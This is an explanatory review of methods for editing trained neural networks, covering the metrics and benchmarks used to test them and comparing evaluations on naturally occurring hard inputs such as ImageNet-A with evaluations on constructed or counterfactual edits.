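# Evaluating Model Editing Methods on Naturally Occurring Hard Inputs

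## What it means to edit a model, and how edits are tested

Model editing means changing what a trained neural network does on chosen inputs, cheaply and without retraining it, while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. A neural network is a large function whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters (also called weights), which training sets from data. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training the language model LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost over $2.4 million. Repeating that for every mistake found after release would be too expensive.

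Mistakes are also hard to fix one at a time. In most networks, the output for any input depends on all the parameters, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) gave an early formal treatment of the problem and described the two workarounds that practitioners used at the time. One was to retrain from scratch with the misclassified input added to the training data. The other was a lookup table that overrides the network's output on known bad inputs, which fails when a new photograph shows the same object from another angle.

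*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that labelled some photographs of volleyball as basketball. An edit takes one such photograph and the label "volleyball". It should correct the classifier's label for that photograph and others like it, without changing how it labels dogs or teapots. Facts in a language model can be edited in the same way. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek" to both the original question and a reworded version, and its answers about other facts stayed the same.

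Researchers have mostly tested editing methods on artificial cases, such as images with random labels or deliberately false facts. A smaller body of work uses naturally occurring inputs that the model gets wrong. It is hard to judge whether using natural inputs changes the conclusions about these methods unless we define precisely what an edit is and what makes one good.

### The formal statement

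Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x. A pair (x, y) specifies the edit: an input and the output that the editor wants for it. The edit replaces θ with new parameters θ′ such that

f(x; θ′) = y, and f(x′; θ′) = f(x′; θ) for every other input x′.

De Cao and colleagues put it similarly. Nobody can check "every other input", so they used a finite sample.

The condition on other inputs is too strong if read literally, because it would forbid the edit from changing the output for a paraphrase of x. De Cao and colleagues therefore allowed for a set of equivalent inputs whose outputs should change along with the output for x. Yang and colleagues later included this in their definition by giving each edit a neighbourhood N(x, y) of related cases. The edited network should output y′ for any case (x′, y′) in the neighbourhood, and its output for any input outside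 the neighbourhood should stay the same.

Whoever builds the test must decide which inputs belong to the neighbourhood, because the mathematics does not determine its boundary. For a question, the neighbourhood usually contains paraphrases. For a photograph, it contains "semantically similar" pictures, such as those of the same category, a criterion that leaves a good deal to judgment. Two of the three standard measures depend on this choice of boundary.

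### Three measures, and a toy case

Edit success, also called reliability, efficacy or success rate, is the share of edits after which the model gives the desired output on the edited input. Generalization is the share of related inputs on which the correction also holds. Locality is the degree to which the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs stays the same.

Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong, and to correct each answer an engineer edits a fresh copy of the original model. After each edit, the engineer asks the edited copy the question it was meant to fix, two paraphrases of that question, and five unrelated questions.

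| Measure | What the engineer checks | Outcomes as wanted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 10 edited questions | 9 give the new answer | 90% |
| Generalization | 20 paraphrases | 13 give the new answer | 65% |
| Locality | 50 unrelated questions | 47 give the same answer as before | 94% |

The 47 unchanged answers may include wrong ones. Locality in this sense rewards a model for staying as it was, errors included.

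Papers on classifiers often report drawdown instead, which is the mean change in overall test error caused by a single edit. Lower drawdown is better. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 1,000 test images, an error rate of 20%. Ten separate edits leave it with 203, 201, 200, 210, 202, 200, 205, 204, 200 and 205 errors. The mean is 203 errors, or 20.3%, so the drawdown is 0.3 percentage points.

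Drawdown is the less strict of the two measures. An edit that breaks five correct labels and repairs five wrong ones has a drawdown of zero, even though ten outputs changed. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of their question-answering model to make an edit, its test performance fell by 4.5%, but it kept only about 68% of its original predictions. They argue that the stricter measure matters for a deployed system because its owners may have analysed and tested the old predictions at length.

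The same metric name can mean different things in different papers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses "edit success" for average accuracy over the edited input and its paraphrases together. By that definition, the ten toy edits would score (9 + 13)/30, or 73%, instead of the 90% in the table. Tests also differ in what they count as a correct answer. Some require the wanted answer to be the model's top choice, others require only that it become more probable than the old one, and some feed the model parts of the correct answer while scoring it.

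No single measure is enough, since a network that answered every question with "Windhoek" would have perfect edit success and perfect generalization on the Namibia edit. In the toy case, we applied each edit to a fresh model. Sequential editing applies all ten to the same model one after another, so their order also matters, and the seventh may undo the second.

### Five families of methods

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which runs gradient descent on the one corrected example until the output changes. It tends to overfit, so the network learns one wording of the question and gets worse on other inputs. FT-M limits this harm by training a single layer on the words of the new answer. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them.

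Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the network stores a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced recall of facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. Its method, ROME, treats the weight matrix W of one such layer as a table that maps keys (subjects, such as the Space Needle) to values (what the network recalls about them). ROME adds a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change, to W. This matrix is computed so that the subject's key now yields a value that leads to the new answer, while the other entries change as little as possible. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

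A learned editor is a second network that computes the change to the model being edited. Its designers train it beforehand on many sample edits, rewarding edits that work and penalising side effects. KE, from De Cao and colleagues, uses the question, the old answer and the new one to rescale the fine-tuning gradient. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, transforms the gradient directly. The gradient for a d × d weight matrix has d² entries, but each token's contribution factors into two vectors of length d. Working on those vectors made MEND practical for models with more than ten billion parameters.

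Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately. GRACE saves the internal activation that a failed input produced, a replacement value that leads to the right output, and a radius. If a later input's activation falls within that radius of the saved one, GRACE substitutes the replacement value. All other inputs pass through the network as before. WISE keeps a separately trained copy of part of the network and routes inputs to it when they seem to concern an edit.

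An editing method can also supply the fact in the prompt and change nothing inside the network. IKE places the new fact and some worked examples before the question. MeLLo first retrieves the relevant fact from a store of edits. For these methods, and for stored corrections, θ′ in the formal statement has to stand for the whole modified system.

### ZsRE and CounterFact

Most published comparisons of these methods on language models use one or both of two test sets, the older of which is ZsRE. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, originally built it for extracting facts from text. They paid crowdworkers to write question templates such as "What did x do for a living?" and kept 1,192, covering 120 kinds of relation. They then filled in names from the database Wikidata, which produced over 30 million examples for roughly $1,250 of crowd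 work. Although people wrote the phrasings, the resulting questions were generally not ones that anyone had wanted answered.

One item concerns the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank. The edited question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the desired answer is 1958. A clumsy paraphrase ("What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?") tests generalization. A randomly drawn question about when the Wave Hill walk-off (an Australian strike) ended tests locality.

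Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, because they wanted edits that require a substantial change. Every target answer is false. In one record, the prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the true completion is Ankara, and the edit must change it to Glasgow. Two paraphrases of the prompt test generalization. Ten prompts test locality, and they are closer to the edit than those in ZsRE. They concern other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and the edited model should still place them there.

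The choice of locality prompts strongly affects how well a test distinguishes editors. On ZsRE, Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on the language model GPT-2 XL, and accuracy on the unrelated question stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for all of them, against 24.2% for the unedited model, so the results barely differed. On CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, the unedited model preferred the true answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% after ROME edits and 5.5% after edits by a version of MEND trained on CounterFact. That version of MEND had perfect edit success and 97% on paraphrases, so it had learned to give the new answer almost everywhere.

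ROME's locality score falls sharply on a harder test. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) puts the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt, so that a sentence like "The Louvre is in Rome" precedes a question about something else. This lowered ROME's score on GPT-2 XL from 76% to 14%. The distracting sentence itself accounts for less than half of the drop, since the unedited model fell from 78% to 52%. A locality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced it.

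### Natural, true and confirmed

Descriptions of a test as "synthetic" or "realistic" often conflate three separate properties. The first is whether the input is natural, meaning that the photograph or question arose in the world rather than being made by researchers for the test. The second is whether the desired output is true. The third is whether the model gets the input wrong before the edit, and whether anyone checked. An input that a given model gets wrong is a hard input for that model, and a failure that someone has checked is a confirmed error.

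Random-label edits show that an edit can use a natural input without correcting a mistake. Sinitsin and colleagues took photographs from the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and assigned each a label drawn uniformly from the ten. The images are natural, but the assigned label is correct only one time in ten. Their unedited network had an error rate of 6.3%, so only about 0.1 × 6.3% of the edits, or roughly 6 in 1,000, assigned the right label to an image the network had misclassified. Nearly all the others taught the network a mistake or assigned a label it already gave.

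CounterFact has constructed inputs and false targets, so a model can fail to give the target before editing and still be right, as when it completes the Gazi University prompt with "Ankara". Even this weaker kind of failure is not guaranteed, since unedited GPT-2 XL already rated the false answer as more probable than the true one in 22.2% of the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues tested.

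ZsRE is harder to classify, because researchers have used its questions with different targets. Meng and colleagues describe its records as true facts, and the Panzer 58 item fits that description. De Cao and colleagues, who brought the dataset into model editing, used the model's runner-up answers as targets without checking whether they were true. Their model answered 22.1% of the questions correctly, and changing those answers to a runner-up would normally make them wrong. Mitchell and colleagues likewise sampled targets from a model's top-ranked predictions.

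| Kind of edit | Natural input? | True target? | Confirmed error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on CIFAR-10 | Yes | One time in ten | No |
| CounterFact | No | No, by design | No |
| ZsRE with runner-up answers | No | Unchecked | No |
| ZsRE with true answers | No | Yes | Only if the tester filters |
| Volleyball taken for basketball | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Filtering constructed questions to keep only those a model answers wrongly yields confirmed errors. Hartvigsen and colleagues object to synthetic edits, by which they mainly mean randomly flipped labels, and say that they correct "authentic mistakes" instead. One of their three tasks nevertheless draws on ZsRE, where the model's errors are real even though the questions are constructed.

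Checking that a model gets a question wrong before editing it also ties the test to that model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (the photographer Horacio Coppola), and edited each model only on those it had got wrong. That left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat and 10,213 for Mistral-7b, so the test used a different set of questions for each model. For ZsRE and CounterFact, they kept the usual 10,000 records each, regardless of how the models had answered beforehand.

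## Arguments for natural test inputs and for constructed ones

Collecting inputs that a model gets wrong is slow, and the resulting test may suit only that model. Random labels and false facts take almost no effort to produce, and a researcher can use them on any model. Anyone arguing for natural inputs therefore has to show that tests built from constructed ones are misleading. Most of the evidence for this comes from fields close to model editing.

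### Real mistakes have a pattern

Sinitsin and colleagues used random labels in most of their experiments, but they also gave the simplest objection to using such labels. Someone who repairs an image classifier is far more likely to need to change "plane" to "bird" than to "truck" or "ship". On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, a standard network ranked the correct class first less than 1% of the time but usually ranked it in the top hundred of a thousand classes. A label drawn at random would be in the top hundred one time in ten. Tests with random targets therefore mostly measure edits that nobody will request, and these edits probably require a larger change than a typical repair does.

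This argument counts against uniformly random targets, but not against all constructed ones. A researcher who knows the pattern of real errors can construct targets that follow it. Sinitsin and colleagues found that training on ordinary photographs with targets of matching rank worked about as well as training on the difficult photographs.

A similar complaint applies to language models. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) observes that nearly all evaluations measure how well a method turns true outputs into false ones, and cites earlier work which found that injecting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. If that holds generally, a high score on CounterFact overstates how well the same method would repair an error.

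### What networks learn from random labels

Hartvigsen and colleagues object to random labels, arguing that learning them is "vastly different" from learning natural ones. They rely on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same image classifiers once on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and once on random ones. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, one network reached 100% accuracy on its training images both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

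The experiment supports a narrower claim than Hartvigsen and colleagues make. Fitting the random labels needed no change of settings and only slightly more training time. The difference appeared on new images, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) summarises the result as low training error in both cases but high test error after training on random labels.

For editing, this suggests that edit success may look much the same with random targets as with true ones, but that generalization is not well defined when targets are random. Correcting a misclassified photograph of a plane to "plane" implies that other planes should get the same label, but if an edit relabels the photograph as "truck", nothing determines what the classifier should call other planes.

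The analogy is also loose, because Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, whereas an edit changes a trained network on one example. Networks also learn something from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that earlier training on random labels sometimes sped up learning on a later task and sometimes slowed it down, depending on the set-up.

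### Constructed damage and natural change

Research on robustness offers a more direct comparison, because it has tested the same models on both kinds of input. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, using existing images altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes (small pixel changes computed to cause an error). Others used unaltered photographs from a new source, such as ImageNetV2, which was collected to replicate the original test set.

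More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the changed-test accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 70% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

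Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Some methods that train on synthetic changes did improve robustness to natural ones. DeepAugment, which trains on synthetically transformed images, gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on pictures such as paintings and sculptures when Taori and colleagues tested it with a related technique. Adversarial training gained an average of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames, but it lowered overall accuracy, and networks of one common design did 8.5 points worse on those frames with it than without it.

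Later evidence is more favorable to constructed tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A model's mean score across all the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with its score on the real photographs. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and artificial brightness changes predicted performance at night poorly (0.270). Artificial frost (0.680) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

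The two studies may disagree partly because they treated overall model quality differently. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, which both rise when a model is better overall, while Taori and colleagues subtracted that effect. The studies also used different tasks. Neither group edited a model, so their results give only a reason to suspect that a ranking of editing methods on constructed inputs will not carry over to natural ones. Testing this would require running the same methods on both kinds of input.

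### Why use a deliberately false target

One weakness of true targets is that the model may already give them. On ZsRE, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the questions that the editors were supposed to fix, so part of every editor's score was not due to editing. Meng and colleagues instead built CounterFact from assertions that "would not have been observed in pretraining". In one record, which *AKEW* (2024) uses as an illustration, the maker of the iPhone 5 changes from Apple to Iveco, a truck manufacturer. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues likewise describe CounterFact's targets as statements with a low probability before the edit.

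A false target is only a partial safeguard, since GPT-2 XL already preferred some of the false answers before editing. Asking the model beforehand is a better safeguard and works equally well for natural questions. The main advantage of false targets is convenience, because the same records can be used for every model without filtering.

Counterfactual edits also differ from corrections of real errors in what the method has to overwrite. To make a model say that Iveco makes the iPhone, a method has to overwrite something the model has probably read thousands of times. A real error may concern an obscure subject about which the model has little to overwrite. Meng and colleagues call their counterfactual assertions difficult compared with ZsRE, whereas the work that Hase and colleagues cite found it easier to introduce falsehoods than to correct mistaken beliefs. Both can be right because they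 compare counterfactual edits with different things.

### Consequences that nobody can label

Correcting one fact should often change a model's other answers, but the right changes can be unclear, a problem that Hase and colleagues think natural inputs make worse. Suppose biologists discover a new species and an editor adds the fact that it is a vertebrate. The model's estimate of the chance that it is venomous should then change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Or suppose an editor adds the fact that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from another country, and there is no label showing which answer is correct.

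Existing test sets contain simpler faults of the same kind. ZsRE labels the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", although a Google search lists thirteen professions for him. As models learn more, more of their remaining errors are on expert questions, where the consequences of a correction are hardest to label.

Hase and colleagues instead built a small world in which the right consequences of an edit can be calculated. They took names and facts from Wikidata and linked ten relations in five pairs, so that a person's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. From these they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) containing 100,000 true facts and some noise, and trained a language model with 83 million parameters only on this corpus. They call the data semi-synthetic because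 the names and frequencies are real but the researchers chose the dependencies.

An ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, supplies the correct answers. It counts how often the corpus states each possibility and adds one to every count. Suppose there are only three universities, and eight sentences place a woman at A, two at B and none at C. The adjusted counts are 9, 3 and 1, so the agent gives C a probability of 1/13, or about 8%. An edit that places her at C counts as, say, 1,000 new sentences, which raises the probability to 1,001/1,013, or 98.8%. The agent then works out her occupation from

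P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university),

where the sum runs over the universities. If 60% of people from C are politicians, against 10% of those from A and B, the probability that she is a politician rises from 14% to 59%.

Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 test edits using LoRA with rank-one matrices. The table shows how often the language model's answer to a linked question agreed with the agent's, counting only the edits after which the agent changed its answer.

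| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Linked fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, different subject | 91% | 90% |
| Different relation, different subject | 98% | 98% |

These edits almost never changed the linked answers, though they do very well on the usual measures, succeeding every time and leaving other subjects almost untouched. In one case, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change.

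Several features of the design limit what we can conclude from that 1%. Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on one small model, and grant that a larger one might do better. The model handled logical wording badly even before any edit, so its failures on sentences with "true" or "not" are little evidence about editing. The agent infers a person's occupation only from the university and gives no separate weight to sentences about that person's own occupation. An agent with different assumptions could reasonably have kept the old answer, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of Bayesian model is open. Still, no collection of real questions could have provided a target probability for every linked fact.

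### Negated questions and fact-checking

Constructed questions can also distinguish between two explanations for the same correct answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether an edit adds a fact to the model or only links a name to a word. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

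One CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues edited the model either with the statement that her mother tongue is English or with the statement that it is not English. They then asked it to complete either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" or the same prompt ending in "is not". In all four combinations they counted how often the model produced exactly the word "English". The share should be high when the edit and the prompt match and low when they conflict. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3, with two further sets of constructed edits, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact:

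| Edit | Prompt | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3 gave the edited answer to the negated prompt only 4% to 8% of the time, regardless of the editing method.

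The third row is also hard to interpret. CounterFact's targets are false, so "her mother tongue is not English" is true of the real Darrieux, and an unedited model might complete the sentence that way. Scores for the unedited models would show how often this happens, but Liu and colleagues don't report them.

The fourth row is much harder to explain away. An edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English gives the model no reason to drop French, yet the answer became English. This happened in 76% to 86% of cases across the nine methods on CounterFact. This may be because these methods look up the subject by the network's activation at its last word. The network processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so that activation is the same for both statements. The result applies only to this family of methods, since Liu and colleagues did not test learned editors or stored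 corrections such as GRACE.

Their other test turns the edited fact into a statement and asks the model whether it is true. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT had 93.4% edit success on CounterFact, but the model then judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. On Llama-3, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. But after edits on MQuAKE by EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen2.5 judged 74.1% of the statements true, although edit success was only 38.2%.

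The scoring rule makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but counted those that went from true to false as failures.

Neither test requires the edit to be false. Researchers could ask the same negated and true-or-false questions after correcting a real mistake, so a test can combine natural edits with constructed probes.

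### What natural sets cost

People have to label natural inputs, and their labels can be wrong or can depend on when they were assigned. ObjectNet, one of the photograph collections that Taori and colleagues used, was later criticised for the quality of its labels, although classifiers still did much worse on it after the critic accounted for this. Natural sets can also contain deliberate alterations. For their test on court cases, Hartvigsen and colleagues relabelled some topics in the training data to strengthen a real shift in the labelling rules.

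Selecting inputs because one model fails on them creates a different distortion. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from the web that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of at least eight on ImageNet-A.

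The same thing happened in language with Swag, a test of common sense whose makers had filtered it against existing models. The best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert, and two months later the new model BERT scored 86%. Newer models soon make few errors on a set of hard inputs, so testers have to filter again to find errors for editing to correct.

Real-world facts also go out of date. One record in *AKEW*, which includes both real and invented updates, replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the United Kingdom's head of government and gives no end date. Sunak left office in July 2024, so applying the record today would introduce an error. CounterFact ages more slowly because its invented edits, such as one that attributes Apple's phone to Iveco, are unlikely to come true.

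Hase and colleagues suggest instead editing models with facts that postdate their training data. The model cannot have learned those answers beforehand, and the labels are up to date. But a recent event may be a poor substitute for an old fact that the model has always gotten wrong, and Hase and colleagues leave open whether success on one predicts success on the other.

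## Photographs that fool classifiers: editing on ImageNet-A

Sinitsin and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly by running the same editing procedure on both. They made 1,000 edits that gave photographs random labels, then 1,000 that gave ImageNet-A photographs their true labels. ImageNet-A was not designed for testing editing, and the way its photographs were chosen affects what the second test can show.

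### Selecting 7,500 failures

An adversarial example is normally an input that an attacker has altered to make a model fail. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead searched a huge number of unaltered photographs for ones that a classifier already got wrong, and called these natural adversarial examples. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, define the term as a natural image that the classifier labels differently from a perfect human judge, so the term means the same as "natural hard input".

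Hendrycks and colleagues first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that mistaking one for another would be a gross error. Calling a Persian cat a candle reveals more about a classifier's faults than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also dropped classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that had changed since 2012, such as "iPod". Then they downloaded pictures from Flickr and from iNaturalist, a site where users post and label photographs of wildlife. They relied on users' labels rather than image search engines, which rank pictures with neural networks and so could have left out the photographs that such networks get wrong.

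Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two versions of the classifier ResNet-50, running each on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if the classifiers got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They allowed each confusion (Persian cat for lynx was a common one) at most 15 times and picked the final images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, which a basic filter cut to 8,925. They shortlisted 1,452 of these and included 80 in the collection, though hundreds more would have been suitable.

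ImageNet-A's photographs are therefore natural, but they are not a representative sample of classifier mistakes. The dataset excludes near misses, such as a photograph on which the right class came a close second with 30% confidence, and confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier. Someone repairing a deployed classifier would probably encounter many errors of both kinds.

Networks that were not used in the filtering also misclassify almost all of the photographs. ResNet-18, which Sinitsin and colleagues edited, gets 1.15% of them right, and a newly trained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, gets 2.17%. In another experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, a network that scored 89.22% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes scored 1.31% on ImageNet-A.

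### Why these photographs fool a network

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of failure. In one photograph, ResNet-50 labels a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although there is no pumpkin or carved face. In another, it labels a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby, and the label becomes correct when the colours change. Backgrounds also mislead it, because in the training photographs nails often appear on wood and hummingbirds beside feeders. It classifies successive frames of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A smaller share of the photographs are foggy, out of focus or partly hidden behind plants.

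Misleading context may also explain why the same photograph fools many networks. Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the sea as a cue for "shark" and so may fail on a shark lying on sand. If a cue appears with the same label in most training sets, networks trained separately will learn the same shortcut.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, attribute classifiers' errors on ImageNet-A mainly to texture. They ran a classifier on synthetic pictures of 56 textures and recorded which objects it predicted for each. They then assigned every photograph the texture whose pattern of predictions best matched the classifier's output on that photograph. By this measure, over 90% of ImageNet-A photographs contain a texture other than the dominant one for their true class.

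A figure much lower than 90% would be surprising, because the measure infers the texture from the classifier's output. On these photographs the output almost always favours a wrong class, so the best-matching texture will usually be one associated with a wrong class. Hoak and colleagues checked the measure on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where ten graduate students choosing among four textures agreed with it 61% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Texture probably matters for many of these failures, but the 90% figure is weak evidence of how many.

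Part of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes only from how the photographs are framed. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that enlarging each photograph and keeping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, so cropping would correct the classification of roughly one photograph in seven without editing the model.

### How Editable Training works

The learned editors described earlier train a second network to compute the change. Sinitsin and colleagues' Editable Training instead trains the classifier itself, so that ordinary gradient descent can later edit it with little effect on its other predictions.

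The editor is simple. For a photograph x and a wanted label y\*, it measures how far y\* is from being the network's top answer:

ℓ(θ) = max log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y\* | x, θ),

where the maximum runs over all labels y. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a volleyball 60% for "basketball" and 20% for "volleyball". Then ℓ = log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and it reaches zero once "volleyball" is on top. The editor repeats the step

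θ ← θ − α∇ℓ(θ)

until ℓ is zero, or gives up after a fixed number of steps, which was ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The constant α sets the size of a step.

The form of the step matters a good deal, even for a network with no special preparation. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, plain gradient descent had a drawdown of 3.8%. RMSProp, a variant that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, reduced this to 1.77% when it changed only one block of layers. Sinitsin and colleagues used RMSProp for the ImageNet experiments.

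Editable Training rehearses such edits during training. At each step it takes an image and a target label, runs the editor, and obtains edited parameters θ̂. It then scores the original parameters θ on three things at once:

Obj(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ).

L_base is the usual training loss. The edit term, L_edit = max(0, ℓ(θ̂)), is zero if the rehearsed edit succeeded and positive if the wanted label still trails. The locality term is

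L_loc = E D_KL( p(y | x′, θ) ‖ p(y | x′, θ̂) ),

the average, over other images x′, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the edit. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The constants c_edit and c_loc set how much weight each term gets.

Every step of the editor is differentiable, so the training procedure can compute how a small change in θ would have altered the outcome of the edit. It uses this to adjust θ, then discards the edited parameters θ̂. After many practice edits, the network labels images much as before, but a few gradient steps can now change one label with little effect on the rest.

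The locality term, L_loc, is stricter than drawdown, which Sinitsin and colleagues use to judge the result. If an edit lowers the network's confidence in a teapot from 70% to 55%, the label stays the same, so L_loc changes but drawdown does not. Their drawdown also differs slightly from the usual one because they average the absolute change in test error, so an edit that lowered the error would count as damage.

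Too much weight on locality raises the classifier's test error. On CIFAR-10, Editable Training with c_loc = 0.01 cut drawdown from 1.77% to 0.86% and left test error at 6.3%. Raising c_loc to 0.1 cut drawdown further, to 0.65%, but test error rose to 7.19%.

For ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, which took under 48 hours on one graphics card. Each edit then took less than 150 milliseconds. Here L_base penalized the network for departing from its original predictions, a technique called distillation. Distillation alone slightly improved the network, so they added a baseline trained with distillation but without the edit and locality terms. In the best version, they added a layer after the last convolutional layer and edited only that layer.

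Editable Training needed the extra layer to reduce drawdown substantially. When the editor changed an existing block instead, Editable Training lowered drawdown on random-target edits only from 3.89% to 3.78%. With the extra layer, drawdown was 0.57% for Editable Training, compared with 2.80% for the distilled baseline.

### Random labels and true labels compared

Sinitsin and colleagues measured drawdown on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's standard test for both the random-target edits and the ImageNet-A edits. For the ImageNet-A test, they trained two more versions of the network with different rehearsals.

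| Version of ResNet-18 | Drawdown, 1,000 random-target edits | Drawdown, 1,000 ImageNet-A edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 3.89% (existing block) or 9.18% (extra layer) | 4.54% |
| Distilled | 2.80% | 1.62% |
| Editable Training, rehearsed on random targets | 0.57% | 0.314% |
| Editable Training, rehearsed on targets of matched rank | – | 0.146% |
| Editable Training, rehearsed on ImageNet-A | – | 0.167% |

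The methods rank in the same order in both columns. Editable Training had about a fifth of the distilled network's drawdown both on random targets (0.57 against 2.80) and on ImageNet-A (0.314 against 1.62). The random-label results were therefore enough to pick the better of the two for ImageNet-A.

However, this is a weak test of whether rankings carry over. Three networks can be ranked in only six ways, and all three were edited with gradient descent, so the comparison covers ways of preparing a network but not families of editing method. The size of the advantage also varied with the network. On the deeper DenseNet-169, random-target drawdown fell only from 1.67% to 0.96%.

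With true labels on ImageNet-A, drawdown was 42% lower for the distilled network and 45% lower for Editable Training than with random labels. An average edit to the distilled network changed the number of errors on 50,000 photographs by about 1,400 with random labels and about 810 with ImageNet-A. The comparison is less clear for the pre-trained network, whose 4.54% drawdown with ImageNet-A lies between its two random-label figures.

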